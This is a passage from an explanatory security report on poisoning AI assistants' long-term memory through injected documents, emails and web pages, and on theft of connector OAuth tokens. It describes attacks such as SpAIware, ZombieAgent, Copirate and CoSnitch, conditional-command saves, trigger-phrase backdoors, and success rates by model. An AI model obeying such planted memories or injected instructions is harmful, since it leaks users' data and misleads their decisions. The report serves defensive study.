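*M* is the memory before the session, and *U* is everything the user supplies, including the document. *W* is the process that decides what to save, and *M′* is the memory afterwards. The second equation covers a later session:

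$$y = G\big(U',\ R(U', M')\big)$$

The user makes a new request, *U′*. The retrieval step *R* picks the relevant entries from memory, and the model *G* uses them to produce the answer *y*. The hostile document was part of *U*, which does not appear in the second equation. Deleting the email or file after the first session changes nothing, because the assistant now works from the note it saved in memory.

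The usual responses to a break-in, such as changing the password or revoking a connector's token, cut off access to the mailbox but leave the assistant's memory unchanged. Someone still has to find and remove the false entry, which is hard when Copilot keeps no log of memory changes and ChatGPT's memory summary is incomplete. An administrator who discovers a hostile email may have no reliable way to tell whether it altered the assistant's memory.

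The attack succeeds only if the assistant stores the entry, retrieves it later and acts on it. Once the entry is stored, the attacker does not have to send anything more, because every related request gives the entry another chance to take effect.

### Why a memory carries more weight than an email

An email in a search result normally comes with a sender and a date, which give the model some basis for doubting it, but a stored note often has neither. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe how a model that condenses a session into notes may rewrite something it read in an outside source as if it were part of the user's own history. For example, if an email claims that a supplier has new bank details, the note might read "The user pays this supplier at the new account", which presents the claim as an established habit and omits the sender's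 name.

The note's position in the context also matters. When Cisco investigated Claude Code, the tool put user memories into the system prompt, which contains the vendor's standing instructions and carries extra weight. With a poisoned memory there, Claude Code presented insecure programming practices as good ones. Anthropic has since moved user memories out of the system prompt, which lowers their authority but cannot restore information about where a memory came from.

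Assistants are supposed to act on memories without being asked, because that makes the feature useful. Pulipaka and colleagues found that false memories worked best when they resembled helpful background, such as a preference or a step in a workflow. The assistant could follow such a memory and still appear to be doing what the user wanted.

Training a model not to store commands is one defence, but it does not cover false facts, which contain no commands. Anthropic's instructions to Claude include a rule against storing commands. *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, describes a test from spring 2026 that used an image of a puzzle whose solution was a set of invented facts about the user. In all ten attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 either suspected an injection or questioned whether it should save the facts, but in five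 it saved them, including the claim that the user was an astronaut at NASA. These facts were harmless, but a false note that the user has already approved a certain supplier would look much the same.

### How often poisoning succeeds

Many early studies of memory poisoning assumed conditions that made the attack too easy. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises one attack that works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times, and others that require direct access to the memory store or the user's credentials. An attacker who already has those credentials has little need to poison the memory.

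Pulipaka and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker, who controls only a document that the user gives to the assistant. They built 700 test cases, each pairing a realistic document, such as a news article or a legal filing, with a false memory to plant. In 500 cases the false memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, or how the assistant should talk. In the other 200 it concerned actions, such as where to upload files. They used one language model to write the hostile text and another to analyze why the text had failed, then had the first model revise it. This process produced a template that worked for many documents and many false memories.

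The table shows results for models that managed their own memory through a tool. For the last two columns, the researchers ran separate sessions on related tasks with the false memory already in place, so they could test the later steps properly even on models that rarely stored anything false.

| Model | Stored a false preference or belief | Stored a false rule about actions | Later retrieved the action rule | Acted on it once retrieved |
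|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

The models differ most in whether they store the false memory. Claude rarely saved rules about actions, but it followed them in 60% of cases once they were in its memory. An organisation should therefore not expect a model that is cautious about what it saves to ignore a bad entry that got in another way.

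The attack's success also depends heavily on whether the later request is related to the false memory. For unrelated requests, the software retrieved action rules in only 13% to 18% of cases. The full attack, from reading the document to acting on the memory, succeeded in 41% to 74% of related requests for preferences and beliefs, depending on the model, and in 3% to 66% for actions. The rate never exceeded 5% for unrelated requests, so an attacker who knows what the target works on has a large advantage.

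The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when the researchers ran it in a set-up modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, with different rules for marking documents and saving notes. So a buyer can't judge a product's security by its model alone. The wording of the attack mattered even more. An older attack, which hid the false memory in a fake customer review, succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 4.2% of the preference cases, while the refined template succeeded in 99.8%. A vendor that tests only with simple attacks could wrongly conclude that its product's memory is safe.

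Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of three live websites. The false memory reached ChatGPT and Claude in 24 cases each and Kimi in 22. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so these figures show that the method works on real products but don't measure how often an average attempt would succeed. They did not report a live test of Gemini. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, and the rates for today's assistants may be quite different.

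### Eager memory is easier to poison

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, compare two open-source agents whose designs treat memory very differently. They start by identifying four ways in which text gets into an agent's long-term memory:

- **Explicit instruction.** Something in the context tells the agent to save a piece of information, and the agent does so.
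- **Standing policy.** The developer has told the agent to save whatever seems relevant, and the model decides what qualifies.
- **Compaction.** The software condenses a long conversation when it runs out of room or the session ends, and saves the result.
- **Learned procedure.** The agent turns a completed task into a set of steps that it can reuse.

A poisoned procedure is especially dangerous because it directs the agent's actions, while a false fact only informs them. One of the two agents, HERMES, revises its procedures after using them and treats any step that ran without an error as sound. A hostile step can therefore become more firmly established each time the agent runs it.

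Dash and colleagues trace these openings to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or keep track of who wrote what. Two more come from vague prompts, which tell the agent to save important information without excluding information from outside sources. The other five are in the surrounding software, which, for example, doesn't check the entries the agent decides to save before storing them.

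They then tested six kinds of attack in 3,240 cases on HERMES and the other agent, OpenClaw, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, the first figure is the share of attempts that put the false entry into memory. The second is the share of those entries that affected a later session.

| Attack | How it works | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | The text tells the agent to remember something. | 18%, then 44% | 43%, then 86% |
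| Conditional command | The text tells the agent to save something once the user gives a common reply such as "yes". | 68%, then 14% | 76%, then 93% |
| Repetition | The text repeats a claim until it looks important enough to survive compaction. | 45%, then 11% | 85%, then 70% |
| False fact | The text presents an invented policy or fact as ordinary knowledge. | 8%, then 6% | 65%, then 42% |
| False precedent | The text describes an invented task that supposedly went well. | 32%, then 12% | 73%, then 35% |
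| Poisoned procedure | A task includes a hostile step, which the agent saves with the rest. | Not applicable | 58%, then 62% |

The chance of complete success is the product of the two figures. It was about 9% on OpenClaw and 70% on HERMES for a conditional command, and about 0.5% and 27% for a false fact.

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to two design choices. HERMES saves information more freely and compacts its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls the search tool. They conclude that the features that help an agent with long tasks also make it easier to poison.

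The experiment supports the explanation's claim about poisoning better than its claim about usefulness, which the researchers did not measure. OpenClaw and HERMES may also differ in other ways that affect the result, and two agents are too few to separate the causes. In the email and Slack cases, the researchers gave the agent the hostile text directly instead of having it search for the message. The explanation is still plausible, and it suggests which workplace tools to check first. Copilot's communication memory and Slackbot's weekly extraction were not part of the study, but both save information that nobody asked them to save, so they resemble HERMES more than an assistant that searches old chats on request.

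Filters designed for prompt injection offer only partial protection. Dash and colleagues tested four of them as supplied. The best caught 84% of the attacks that contained explicit instructions or other telltale patterns, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information.

When several people share an assistant's memory, a colleague or someone using a colleague's account can also attack it. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Slack assistant that builds up one memory for a whole channel, so a message from any member can affect the answers that the others get. The attack in the paper plants an entry that stays inactive until a trigger phrase appears. Because the software summarises and rewords what it saves, Wang and colleagues make the trigger look like a proper name, which models tend to copy unchanged. They also link the trigger to the hostile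 claim in a single sentence so that the software stores the two together. The attack succeeded in up to 95% of tests.

### From SpAIware to CoSnitch

Researchers have planted false memories in the major commercial assistants for more than two years. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a 2024 attack on ChatGPT's Mac app. When ChatGPT read a hostile web page, it saved to its memory an instruction to load an invisible image with every answer and put the conversation into the image's address. From then on, the attacker received everything the user and ChatGPT wrote, in new chats as well as old ones.

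OpenAI had closed an earlier report about false memories as a model safety issue, not a security issue. In September 2024, after seeing the full attack, it blocked the use of images to send data out. Web pages and documents could still write to the memory, so an attacker needed only another way to send the data out.

By 2025 OpenAI had added two barriers. ChatGPT could not use its memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, and it could not open web addresses that came from a memory. *ZombieAgent*, published by the security company Radware in January 2026, describes a way round both. ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards. The user shared a hostile file with ChatGPT, which then stored two rules. The first was to look for an email from the attacker with a certain subject line before answering any message, and to follow the instructions in it. The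 second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned.

The stored rule needed no web address, because the email supplied the addresses. An attacker could presumably also change the instructions by sending a new email, without changing the memory again. Radware extracted the data using a list of ready-made addresses, one for each letter and digit, much as Paul later did with Claude. Radware reported the flaws in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. ChatGPT may now remember what it reads through an app, so the old separation no longer seems to hold in that form.

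Microsoft 365 Copilot, which many more offices use for confidential work, had a similar flaw. In a demonstration from Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, the user uploads a biography of Albert Einstein and asks for a summary. Copilot summarizes it normally, then asks whether the answer was helpful. If the user replies "yes" or "no", Copilot saves a hidden instruction from the document to its memory, and the only sign is a small "Memory updated" notice. The attack uses the conditional command from Dash and colleagues' list, and it works partly because the save follows a message from the user.

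Afterwards, whenever the user pasted a password or code into any chat, Copilot displayed a small web page that loaded a font from the attacker's server and included the password or code in the font's address. Hostile documents could also make Copilot delete memories, which would help an attacker hide the attack. Microsoft reported the memory flaws fixed in December 2025 and closed the font route in March 2026. Embrace The Red suspects that the memory fix consists of more training and filtering, which would make false memories less likely but still possible.

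The consumer version of Copilot had the same weakness with uploaded files, and Microsoft said it had fixed this in December 2025 too. That month, Varonis told Microsoft about another flaw in the same product, which it later described in *CoSnitch* (2026). This time the hostile instructions were in a web page. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Copilot gave a plausible one but also wrote the attacker's text to its memory without the user seeing. Microsoft released the patch on 18 August 2026, so the December fix apparently covered files but not web pages.

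According to Varonis, entries in this memory never expire, and they remain even after a password change, session termination or device re-enrolment. In one test, the researchers planted a note that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. An IT employee who later asked Copilot which flaws to patch first could have received dangerous advice, with no data leaving the organisation and no suspicious network traffic.

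CoSnitch also included a link that ran the attacker's prompt as soon as the victim clicked it. The prompt could search a connected Gmail account or list Copilot's memories and send the results out, so the same product was open to both kinds of harm. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited the flaws. The affected product was Copilot Personal, so the direct risk to an employer is mainly from staff who use it for work, although Varonis presents CoSnitch as a threat to enterprises.

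### Companies that plant recommendations

Companies already use memory poisoning as a form of advertising. Microsoft (2026) describes websites that put a "Summarize with AI" button on their articles. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains instructions to summarize the article and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

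Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. One sells security products. Some of the businesses tried to store whole passages of marketing copy. The makers of free software for adding such buttons advertise it as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

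These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many people clicked or how many memories changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour people had reported in Copilot. The findings show that companies are trying to influence assistants' memories, but not that these attempts have changed many purchasing decisions.

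A button like this puts the attacker's text in the user's own input box, so the model receives it as the user's request. The attacker does not have to get the model to treat a stranger's text as an instruction, as with a hostile email. Defences that mark emails and documents as untrusted do not apply to this text.

Microsoft illustrates the possible harm with an invented finance chief who clicks such a button on a blog post. Weeks later, the chief asks the assistant to compare cloud providers, gets a strong recommendation for the company behind the blog, and signs a contract worth millions. The planted entry can also help people other than the company that wrote it, because many of the sites have comment sections or forums. An assistant that has learned to trust the site may also trust anything a stranger posts there.

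## How stolen connector credentials expose an organisation

When an employee connects a hosted assistant to a mailbox or file store, the assistant's supplier usually keeps the resulting tokens on its own servers, along with those of its other customers. An attacker who breaks in and copies the tokens can send requests straight to the mail or file service, which accepts a valid token and returns the data as it would for the assistant. These requests bypass the model, so better training and filters for injected instructions cannot stop the theft.

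### Why a new password may not help

Passwords and second login factors, such as a code from a phone, protect sign-in. The employee passes those checks once, when approving the connector. A thief who has the resulting tokens does not have to sign in, so the employee is not asked for a code.

The refresh token, which the connector uses to renew its access, is the more valuable credential to steal. The IETF, the standards body behind OAuth, warned in its January 2025 security guidance that refresh tokens attract attackers because each one represents all the access the user has granted the connector. In Microsoft's system, a connector with permission to read mail and files can use the same refresh token to get access to both. Each use also returns a new refresh token, so a thief who keeps renewing could retain access until someone revokes it.

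The OAuth standard makes stolen refresh tokens harder to use. A refresh token issued to a supplier's server works only for that supplier's software, so the thief may also need the secret that the software uses to identify itself. Someone with wide access to the supplier's systems may find both. A service can also cancel the old refresh token each time it issues a new one. If the thief and the real connector both hold copies, one of them will eventually present a cancelled token, which alerts the service. Microsoft doesn't cancel the old token when the connector uses it, so it can't detect theft this way.

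The OAuth standard lets each service decide whether a password change cancels refresh tokens. In Microsoft's system, a token held on a supplier's server stays valid when the employee changes their password or resets a forgotten one, and when an administrator resets it in the Azure portal. An administrator's reset in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin centre does cancel the token. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, a new password cancels access and refresh tokens for apps that can read a user's mail, except those built on Apps Script, Google's scripting tool. Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026) lists Gmail access as the condition for this, so a token that covers only Drive may stay valid. An organisation that suspects a theft therefore has to revoke tokens as well as change passwords.

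### Vercel and Context.ai, April 2026

Vercel hosts websites and web applications for other companies. In April 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had read some of its customers' secrets after a break-in at Context.ai, a small maker of AI tools whose customers did not include Vercel.

In June 2025 Context.ai launched an office suite whose AI agents could build documents and, with the user's permission, act in the user's other applications. Its *Security Update* (2026) says that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and that Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad access to Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel's own bulletin does not mention how broad the access was, so this detail comes only from Context.ai, which has a reason to share the blame.

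In March 2026 Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired the forensic firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer, and shut down the environment and the product. It learned only in April, partly from information Vercel supplied, that the intruder had probably taken some users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. Closing a supplier's servers does not by itself cancel tokens that Google has issued.

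According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker reached Vercel's internal systems and decrypted some customers' environment variables, which are settings that an application reads when it runs. These settings often include database passwords and keys to other services. Neither company explains how the stolen token led to control of the whole Google account. The attacker could have used access to the employee's email, because many services send sign-in links and reset codes that way.

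Vercel lets customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading its value back. The attacker read variables without that mark, and Vercel reports no exposure of the sensitive ones. However, Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) points out that the setting was off by default, so a customer's main database password could count as "non-sensitive" because nobody had changed the setting.

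Vercel has not said how many customers lost secrets. It first identified a limited subset of customers and later found a small number of additional accounts. It also found a few customer accounts that seemed to have been compromised separately. Vercel checked with GitHub, Microsoft and others and found no tampering with the software packages it publishes. It closed the incident on 16 October 2026. It had earlier warned that the break-in at Context.ai might affect hundreds of users across many organisations.

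The start date of the compromise is less certain. In a correction on 21 April, Trend Micro dated it to February 2026, when malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer. Trend Micro had initially marked June 2024 as the confirmed date and concluded that the attack had lasted 22 months, which is hard to reconcile with a product that Context.ai launched in June 2025.

The malware explanation comes from Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026). Hudson Rock sells intelligence about computers infected with password-stealing malware, and its records showed that the employee had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox and had several work credentials stolen. This is good evidence of the infection, but Hudson Rock inferred that it led to the breach, calling it the "highly probable" way in. Trend Micro lists Context.ai among the sources that confirm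 the infection, but Context.ai's statement does not mention malware.

The seller's claims deserve still more caution. Someone using the name ShinyHunters, a well-known label in data theft, asked $2 million for the data on a criminal forum, The Stack reported. Computing's *Vercel breach linked to third-party tool as hackers claim data theft* says the seller claimed to have source code and access keys, and posted a sample covering 580 employee accounts. People linked to recent ShinyHunters attacks denied involvement, and Vercel's bulletin does not address the claims. One Vercel customer said OpenAI had warned on 10 April about a leaked key that the customer kept only in Vercel. If so, at least one stolen secret had already leaked nine days before Vercel told its customers, but nobody has corroborated the report.

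### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Eight months before Vercel's disclosure, a thief used tokens from one supplier, the sales-software company Salesloft, to attack hundreds of organisations at once. Salesloft's product Drift is an AI chat agent for business websites. Customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records, and sometimes to email.

According to The Hacker News (2025), Google's security firm Mandiant found that the thief had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, from March to June 2025. The thief then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' OAuth tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the thief got into either system or why it stored the tokens there.

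In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's threat-intelligence team (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thief used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of Salesforce records between 8 and 18 August, then searched them for passwords and keys to cloud services. On 9 August the thief also used tokens from Drift's email connector to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. The thief could reach only mailboxes that someone had connected to Drift. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

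The damage was wider than first estimated. When Google published its report on 26 August, Salesloft was saying customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later, Google advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected. The number that lost data is probably between these figures, since some victims would not have announced it and some exposed tokens may have gone unused.

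Cloudflare (2025) describes one theft in unusual detail. It had installed Drift so that website visitors could contact it, but the stolen credential also gave access to customer-support cases. The thief logged in on 12 August and later spent hours studying how Cloudflare organised its records and how many requests Salesforce would allow. After nearly two days of inactivity, the thief returned to count the cases. On 17 August the thief copied their text in just over three minutes and deleted the export job 24 seconds later.

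Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs, but only after Salesforce and Salesloft alerted it on 23 August, six days after the data was stolen. It found 104 API tokens in the stolen text. These credentials let software use Cloudflare's services, and customers may have pasted them into support requests. Cloudflare replaced all of them and saw no sign of misuse.

Elastic, which makes search software, was less exposed. The thief may have read the incoming mail of one account through Drift's email connector, but Elastic's Salesforce data was unaffected. A few of the emails contained credentials that might still have worked. Nobody had told Elastic it was affected, and it found the problem only because it used Drift and decided to investigate. The damage was small because Elastic had connected so little to Drift. With an assistant connected to every employee's mailbox, the same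 theft could have exposed the whole company's mail.

Criminals have kept using this route. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that Klue, which sells market intelligence, discovered an intruder on 12 June 2026. The intruder had used Klue's connections to get into customers' Salesforce accounts and other sales systems. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at least five cybersecurity firms confirmed the breach had affected them, so expertise in security evidently doesn't protect a customer from a weakness at its supplier.

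SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) attributes the thefts through Drift, Klue and a third supplier, Gainsight, to the ShinyHunters group. It gives a total of up to 700 victims over a year, although Google had counted more potential victims for Drift alone. In November, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) described thieves harvesting access tokens to use AI services at someone else's expense. In all these cases the thieves broke into smaller suppliers, not the makers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot.

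### Files on the user's own computer

Some assistants run on the user's own computer and keep their memory and credentials there in ordinary files. A thief can steal these files without breaching the supplier by using an infostealer, malware that copies passwords and valuable files and sends them to criminals.

One victim used OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Dash and colleagues tested. The OECD's *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data* (2026) records the case in February 2026, and Hudson Rock, which found it, describes the stolen files. A configuration file held the user's email address and a token for the agent's gateway, the program through which other software connects to the agent. If the computer accepted outside connections, an attacker could use the token to control the agent remotely. Another file held a private key, which an attacker could use to pose as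 the victim's device and perhaps reach services paired with it.

The malware also took the agent's memory files. Hudson Rock infers from the agent's instructions that these probably contained daily logs, private messages and calendar entries, but it does not report what was in them. If that is right, the thief had a summary of the user's work without having to open the mailbox. Revoking the tokens would stop further access but could not recover the stolen text.

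The malware collected OpenClaw's data with a general routine that selects files by type and folder name, not with a component designed to interpret that data. Criminals can therefore steal an assistant's memory without knowing anything about prompt injection. Hudson Rock expects malware developers to add dedicated tools, as they already have for Chrome, but this is a forecast from a company that sells protection against infostealers. A single infection is also too little evidence to judge how common such thefts are.

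### Token theft compared with prompt injection

| | Token theft | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Everything within the tokens' scope, for every customer whose tokens the thief can use | Whatever the assistant retrieves and can send through an outbound channel |
| Speed | Starts when the thief chooses. Cloudflare's support cases took just over three minutes to copy. | Usually starts when a user makes a suitable request |
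| Visibility | The connected system may log the requests, but they appear to come from an approved connector. | The answer can look normal, and the customer may have no useful record. |
| Record of harm | Confirmed thefts from many companies | Demonstrations of data theft, and real attempts to plant recommendations in memory |

An attacker with a stolen token can take more data than one using prompt injection, because the token allows them to run the bulk exports that a service provides for legitimate software. In an injection attack, the data has to pass through the model and then through a channel that carries little data, such as the image addresses in GeminiJack. That can be enough to steal a password or a contract price, but it is a poor way to copy a company's support archive.

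Token theft is also easier to repeat across organisations than an attack by injected email. The Drift thief could run the same queries on each customer's Salesforce records, while an injected email has to reach each victim's assistant and then match something the victim asks. Neither method requires the victim to make a mistake during the attack. Customers can limit the damage beforehand by giving connectors narrower, shorter-lived access, but they cannot fix the supplier's security.

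In published incidents, token theft has done far more damage than prompt injection, but these incidents probably understate the harm from injection. Cloudflare was able to use Salesforce's logs to establish which records the thief took and when. A leak through an assistant leaves fewer traces, so some may have gone unnoticed.

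## Estimating what a compromise would expose

A hostile email or stolen token can expose an organisation's client list or almost nothing, depending mostly on what the assistant can reach. An organisation can work that out before it connects the assistant to anything. It should list what the assistant can read, change, remember and send, then estimate the loss separately for an injection, a poisoned memory and a stolen token, because each exposes a very different amount of the same data.

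### Making the list

1. List every connector, including any that people no longer use.
2. For each connector, count what it can read and note where outsiders can add text.
3. Note what it can change, such as files, calendar entries or sharing permissions.
4. Read through the assistant's memory and count the entries.
5. List every outbound channel, including those built into the assistant.

The IT department's records will probably not show every AI app connected to employees' work accounts. Akamai, which sells security services, reports that 47.11% of workplace AI conversations run through personal accounts. The figure is for conversations rather than connected mailboxes, but it is a good reason to check which apps employees have authorised in Google or Microsoft. Old connectors matter too, because apps keep their permissions even when nobody has used them for months (Varonis, *2025 State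 of Data Security Report*, 2025).

For the second step, a permission's name may not show how much it covers. The security blog ad-cloud-sec describes a Microsoft 365 connector whose single token covers meeting transcripts and recordings, private Teams messages, every shared mailbox the user can open, and file search across the whole organisation. The connector sounds harmless because it is read-only and limited to the user's own rights.

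Connectors also need to be checked in combination. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* gives the example of an assistant that can read an internal knowledge base and reply to customers' support tickets. A customer can file a ticket with hidden instructions, and the assistant may then post an internal article as its reply. Neither connector alone would leak the article. Even a tool labelled "read-only" can send data out, because its search queries can carry stolen text.

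Take an invented account manager, Ruth, who has worked at her company for eight years. Her list might look like this:

| Source | What it holds | Where outsiders can add text | What the assistant can change or send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | 40,000 emails | Any incoming email | Send, forward and delete mail |
| Files | 12,000 files she can read | Files shared with outside partners | Edit files and create sharing links |
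| Chat | 60,000 messages in 150 channels | Channels shared with other companies | Post messages as Ruth |
| Memory | 400 entries | Anything the assistant reads and saves | Add and change entries |
| Web search and page reading | Nothing of Ruth's | Any website | Send text out in queries and web addresses |

The three connected sources hold 112,000 items. This is not an extreme case, since 40,000 emails over eight years is about 20 per working day.

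### Three estimates for one employee

Stolen tokens are the easiest case to estimate. If they cover all three sources, the thief can copy all 112,000 items. A thief who keeps renewing the tokens can also read the new emails Ruth receives, about 1,250 a quarter. Her memory entries usually fall outside this estimate, since the assistant's vendor holds them and the tokens open only the connected services. Copilot may be an exception, as it stores memories in the user's mailbox. An estimate for a whole company should include every mailbox but count shared files and channels only once.

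An assessment of a prompt injection needs both an upper limit and a working estimate of the damage. For the upper limit, David C suggests imagining the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the assistant's tools, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. For Ruth, that again means all 112,000 items, plus whatever the attacker could do by sending mail or editing files in her name.

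In a single session, though, the attacker gets only what the assistant both retrieves and sends out. Suppose the hostile text makes the assistant run five searches that return ten items each, so that fifty items, or about 0.04% of the total, enter its context. If the assistant can send data out only in an image address, the attacker may get a line or two from some of those items. If it can send email without asking Ruth, the attacker may get all fifty in full. The numbers of searches and results are assumptions, and an organisation should replace them with figures for its own product.

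An assistant that can create a link to a folder and share it outside the company may expose thousands of files in one action without reading any of them. An estimate that covers only what the assistant reads could therefore be far too low, so the list also includes what each connector can change.

For a poisoned memory, what counts is how many sensitive conversations Ruth has before someone removes the entry. If the entry causes a leak with probability *p* in each of *n* such conversations, the expected number of leaks is:

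$$E = p \times n = 0.8 \times 5 = 4$$

With an 80% success rate and five sensitive conversations, Ruth should expect four leaks. If the conversations leak independently, the chance that none leaks is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

The 80% figure is plausible but pessimistic. In tests of GPT-5.4 by Pulipaka and colleagues, a planted rule about actions took effect in about 81% of related requests. Such a rule seldom came up in unrelated requests, so five of those would produce less than one leak on average. The estimate also assumes that the attacker has already planted the entry.

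However, five conversations may be too few. If Ruth has two sensitive conversations a week and nobody finds the false memory for six months, *n* is 52 and the expected number of leaks is about 42. The organisation can decide how often someone checks for false memories, but it has little control over how well an attacker words them.

### Why the counts mislead

The number of items exposed is an unreliable measure of harm. A single email can be enough to open another account, as with the security code in Varonis's SearchLeak demonstration, while many of the 112,000 items are newsletters, meeting acceptances and messages saying "thanks". Judged only by number of items, the token theft looks thousands of times worse than the injection, and the poisoned memory hardly seems worth preventing.

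Li, Wang and Sun examined how 239 heavily visited websites let users recover their accounts in *Email as a Master Key*. They found that 92.5% relied on email to reset passwords, and that at 81.1% an attacker could take over an account with access to the mailbox alone. The study dates from the late 2010s, and more sites now ask for a second login factor, so today's share is probably lower. None of the six financial sites in the study accepted email alone.

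This danger is greater with a stolen token than with an injection. A thief who can read Ruth's mail can request a password reset at another service and use the link as soon as it arrives. An attacker who relies on hidden instructions has to get the assistant to fetch the message before the link expires.

An assistant's memory can hold a lot of sensitive information in little text. At 20 words each, Ruth's 400 entries would fill about 16 pages, which a thief could read in half an hour. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved about its users and found personal data, as EU law defines it, in 28% of them and specially protected data, such as health information, in 7%. At those rates, 112 of Ruth's entries would contain personal data, and 28 of those would contain specially protected data. These numbers are rough because the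 users were volunteers from a survey platform, not a sample of office workers, and the study sorted the entries with a language model that agreed with human checkers only 74% of the time. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the entries without an explicit request, so Ruth can't estimate what her assistant has stored by recalling what she asked it to remember.

A single entry can also combine facts that a thief would otherwise have to collect from several messages. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that the most sensitive entries in ChatGPT's memory routinely combined a diagnosis with the person's age and location. An attacker may also need few attempts to extract such entries. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) tested a malicious tool on Dify and Coze, two platforms for building AI agents. In most set-ups, the tool extracted more than half of the stored memory. The highest rate was 67.5%,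 which for Ruth would be 270 entries. Those tests used a separate memory product, so the rates may not apply to office assistants.

Counting items also leaves out the other people mentioned in them. HHS (2025), the US health department, describes a case in which criminals got into 45 employees' email accounts at a Californian health network and exposed the data of 189,763 people, or about 4,200 per mailbox. In a smaller case, described by HHS (2026), one employee's account at an addiction clinic in Illinois exposed 1,980 patients. Both break-ins began with phishing and did not involve AI, but a thief with a stolen token for a mailbox can read the same messages. Ruth's mail probably covers fewer people in less intimate detail. Still, her clients and colleagues never agreed to connect an assistant to it, and her estimate should include how many of them a compromise would affect.

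The clinic paid $103,000 to settle the case after investigators found evidence that it had never properly analysed the risks to its patient data. Organisations under similar rules may be legally required to make an estimate like Ruth's.

To correct the counts, Ruth, or an administrator with her consent, can search her mail, chat and files for terms an attacker would use, such as "password reset", "salary" and "confidential". The first page of results is a better guide to the likely harm of an injection than the total of 112,000.

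### Files that were open but hard to find

Ruth has probably never opened most of the 12,000 files she can read. She can read many of them only because someone shared a site with the whole company or added her to a group for a project that ended years ago. Security teams call it oversharing when more people can open a file than its contents justify.

Before assistants, files shared too widely had some protection because they were hard to find. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* gives the example of a site with sensitive personnel documents that is open to all staff. Nobody may notice that the site is open while people have to navigate to it themselves. Once they have Copilot, it returns the documents when someone asks a question that matches them.

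The newest measured figure comes from Cyera's *Announcing the Copilot Risk Report* (July 2026). Cyera assessed hundreds of companies' Microsoft 365 environments and reports that a typical one has more than 23,000 sensitive files open to every employee. Cyera sells data-security software, and the announcement promotes one of its assessments. The announcement does not define "sensitive" or "typical."

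The 2025 report from Varonis, another vendor, gives more detail about its sample, which covers 1,000 organisations and nearly 10 billion files and other cloud items. In 90% of the organisations, all employees could reach sensitive files through Copilot, and the average organisation had more than 25,000 sensitive folders open to all staff. Varonis counted folders and the other vendor counted files, so their similar totals do not confirm each other. Very large companies may also pull the Varonis average up. Even so, if either figure is roughly right, 12,000 readable files is a modest number for someone at a large company.

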